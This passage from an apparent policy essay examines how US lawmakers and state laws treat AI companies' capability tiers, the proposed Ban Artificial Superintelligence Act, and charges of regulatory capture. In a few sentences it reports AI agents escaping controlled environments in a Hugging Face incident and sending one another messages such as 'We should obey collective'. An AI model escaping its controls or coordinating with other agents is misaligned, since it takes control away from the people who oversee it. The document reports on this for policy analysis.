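If Sanders meant OpenAI's tier, he was ahead of the evidence, because OpenAI did not find that Astra had reached Critical until 22 days later, and then only in cybersecurity. He had no access to OpenAI's tests, and nothing in the letter suggests that he was forecasting their results, though he would deserve some credit if he was.

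The companies also promised less than he suggested. OpenAI had promised to stop only until safeguards were in place, and Meta only if it could not mitigate the risk, so if a model reached either company's critical level, the company might only have to strengthen its protections. Three days before the letter, OpenAI had paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. Anthropic's promise was out of date. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had eased its policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

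That change supports Sanders's general complaint better than anything he quotes. If a company can drop a promise to pause when keeping it might mean falling behind, the promise offers little protection when the public would most want it. Unlike the hacking incidents, the tier announcement shows a company reaching a threshold it set itself, and people can then check what it does next.

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that progressives were meanwhile urging House Speaker Mike Johnson to have AI leaders testify under oath about the technology's dangers. In August, the public didn't know how sure OpenAI was about Astra, and such testimony could have established that.

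Neither the letter nor the request was about AGI. Sanders comes closest when he quotes a warning from scientists at the companies of a "real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. That warning concerns automated research, while OpenAI's warning about Astra concerned hacking.

Other members of Congress were worried about the government's own judgements of risk. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner on 4 August, announced a letter from five Democratic senators about the administration's "opaque standards" for deciding whether a model threatens national security. Under a voluntary system set up by the administration, developers could share models with the government before release. The senators' complaint shows that replacing a company's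 tier with an official one doesn't by itself make the judgement easier for outsiders to check.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) covered the two events together and mentioned Greg Brockman's suggestion that Astra might qualify as AGI.

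In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors do not mention Astra, Brockman, or OpenAI's designation of the model as Critical two days earlier. They repeat the companies' promises to stop, but now describe OpenAI's as applying when the technology goes beyond the company's ability to operate it safely. They no longer use the word "critical", although Sanders could now have quoted it accurately. Their evidence is again the Hugging Face incident, including messages that the escaped agents had sent one another, such as "We should obey collective", and the almost two weeks that OpenAI took to discover the breach.

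The Astra release may have affected the bill's timing, but the August letter had already promised legislation, and the announcement reads like a follow-up to that letter. The designation isn't needed to explain why the bill appeared when it did.

The sponsors wrote that the bill would hold the companies "to their words", but it would go well beyond the conditional pauses the companies had promised. It would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

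The definition of superintelligence changed before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. An early version, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term to AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. In the later release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the AI had to exceed human performance across "most" domains. Both versions also include any system that could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the government.

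An AGI that matched people without surpassing them would have been illegal under the first wording but would be legal under the second unless it could also overpower humanity. The first wording might even have covered models already on sale. AI graders already prefer Claude Fable 5's work in GDPval's 44 professions, and a court could have decided that those professions are a "broad range". The revised bill still leaves unclear which humans the AI must exceed, since "human performance" could mean an average person's or the best specialist's.

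The bill covers some of the same abilities as the companies' tiers. Casar said it would halt dangerous abilities such as developing biochemical weapons, or AI developing new AI in place of people. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he said the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Anthropic and OpenAI have thresholds for both abilities. Under the bill, the new department would look for these abilities and supervise their removal, so a company could no longer settle the matter by judging that its model fell just short of a threshold.

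Casar's emphasis on self-improvement is the best argument about the pace of AI in these documents. A lawmaker who wanted to use a tier to argue that AGI was urgent would have a much stronger case with Anthropic's declaration about automated research, which came seven weeks later, than with ASL-3 or the Critical designation.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Some AI company employees endorsed it, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group and a Google DeepMind engineer who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

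In September, a broader group of ten House members from both parties pushed for less drastic laws, asking their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They too cited agents that had escaped from controlled environments. Escapes are easier to explain to voters than capability thresholds, and because they have already happened, lawmakers don't need to defend estimates of what a model might do.

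### What sets off the law

In their laws and bills, lawmakers have mostly used quantities that a court or an accountant could check, rather than the tiers. One might expect them to write the tiers into law if they thought that a higher tier brought AGI closer, or even that it measured danger reliably. The table compares California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, with the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025 and two federal bills. The Senate bill, S. 2938, comes from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its details are from the legislative tracker Congress Docket.

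| Law or bill | What brings a developer or model under it | Harm or ability it targets | AGI or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations, with the main duties for companies that have over $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | No role |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | In most cases, more than 10^26 training operations costing over $100 million | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | No role |
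| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 training operations | Loss of control, weaponisation by adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure, among others | Defines superintelligence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | What the AI can do | Destroying or disempowering humanity | Bans superintelligence |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. The act takes effect in January 2027.

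An operation is a single calculation, and the largest training runs used roughly 10^26 of them when legislators began to use the figure. Computing power follows general ability more closely than a biology tier does, because developers usually get a more capable model by training it with more computing power. But the threshold stays fixed while methods improve, so a later model can match an older one with less computing power and fall below the threshold. Revenue has even less to do with ability. It picks out companies that can afford to comply, so a small firm that built AGI would be exempt from most of SB 53.

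None of these triggers is ASL-3, High, Critical or a Critical Capability Level, and there are good reasons to leave them out. The companies write the definitions and can change them, as Anthropic did with CB-2 in May 2026. The law would have no tiers to refer to for a developer without a published policy, which is how Clark described DeepSeek. The most serious problem is that such a law would discourage precaution and thorough testing. Suppose it required a six-month government review of any model that its developer had designated High. With six months of sales at stake, OpenAI's leaders could have looked at ChatGPT agent's test results and honestly concluded that the case for High was too weak.

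California's SB 53 gives the tiers a legal role but does not make them a trigger. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework describing its thresholds for recognising dangerous capabilities, and the law expressly allows several tiers. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

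California law answers part of Sanders's complaint, because a company that published a promise to stop at a critical threshold and then ignored it would be breaking the law. The company could still rewrite the promise first. The state would learn of the change and the reasons for it, but nobody could make the company keep the old threshold.

A federal discussion draft borrows some of this approach. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists definitions of catastrophic risk, "frontier AI framework" and "large frontier developer", but not of AGI. It also lists a definition of "independent verification organization", which suggests a role for outside checks that SB 53 does not require.

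In the 2025 hearing, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark whether high-risk AI should face mandatory third-party verification. Clark thought it was too early, because industry and government first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. But if transformative AI was 18 months away, as he had forecast, a year spent designing tests would have left only about six months to make them mandatory.

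### The charge of self-interest

Some people think the companies' warnings are mainly a way to get the rules they want. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he thought would hurt start-ups. He was reacting to an essay in which Clark described his fear of the systems Anthropic was building. Amodei replied that Anthropic wanted a national standard, and that SB 53, which it had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

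A month later Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called for AI regulation to become an immediate national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being played by people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence.

Neither man was talking about tiers, but their charge applies to tier announcements at least as strongly, because a company decides for itself when to make one. LeCun's version is harder to answer because the safeguards that go with a high tier, such as classifiers and restricted access, work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it without those safeguards. If a law required ASL-3-style protections for every model that might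 help a novice make a weapon, Anthropic and OpenAI could comply and keep selling their models, while a developer of open models might have to stop releasing its best ones.

Safety and commercial interests overlapped in Clark's 2025 testimony. Alongside his forecast and warnings, he asked Congress for tighter controls on chip exports to China, restrictions on exporting some model weights, faster government purchasing of AI, and 50 gigawatts of new electricity generation by 2027. He also proposed identifying every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and adding AI to that work. These proposals would all have helped Anthropic, and they looked more urgent if powerful AI was about to arrive.

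Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had a commercial interest in opposing the export controls. Two weeks before the hearing, he accused Amodei of thinking AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. By September 2026 Huang was announcing that AGI had arrived, so people can use urgency about AI to sell chips as well as to justify restricting them.

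The regulatory capture theory does not easily explain some of what the companies and lawmakers did next. A company seeking rules that only it could meet would probably have welcomed Khanna's suggestion of mandatory verification, but Clark resisted it. Sanders drew on the companies' promises and incidents to write a bill that would stop their most valuable work and threaten their staff with prison. However, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules in September 2026, and a company may prefer one moderate federal law to many state laws or to Sanders's bill.

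President Trump, whose opposing view mattered most in Washington, promised to "encourage" superintelligence in his speech to the United Nations the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. He said he would not stifle something he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, but he did not argue that the warnings were false or self-serving. He also wanted official documents to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams noted that he seemed unaware that superintelligence already had a specific meaning. If officials follow the instruction, federal documents will use the same word for ordinary AI that the bill uses for a technology it would prohibit.

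Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst who testified beside Clark, made the more considered case for speed. He accepted that the dangers were real but feared that the United States would hold itself back over them and let China overtake it. Tier announcements do little to rebut this argument, because someone can believe every one of them and still hold it. Casar replied that the bill would also commit the government to seeking international agreements so that nobody builds such a system. That dispute depends far more on whether China would agree, and whether anyone could verify its compliance, than on whether a model is rated High or Critical.

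An announcement can serve a company's interests and still be accurate, so a charge of self-interest should make a forecaster examine the evidence more closely. The charge weakens an announcement most when outsiders can check little of the evidence, as with the precautionary biology tiers and Anthropic's declaration about automated research. That declaration followed a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus. American companies can be sued for misleading investors, which discourages them from inventing risks, but they can also be sued for leaving a risk out. A company preparing to sell shares therefore has a legal reason to mention a threshold that it cannot rule out crossing.
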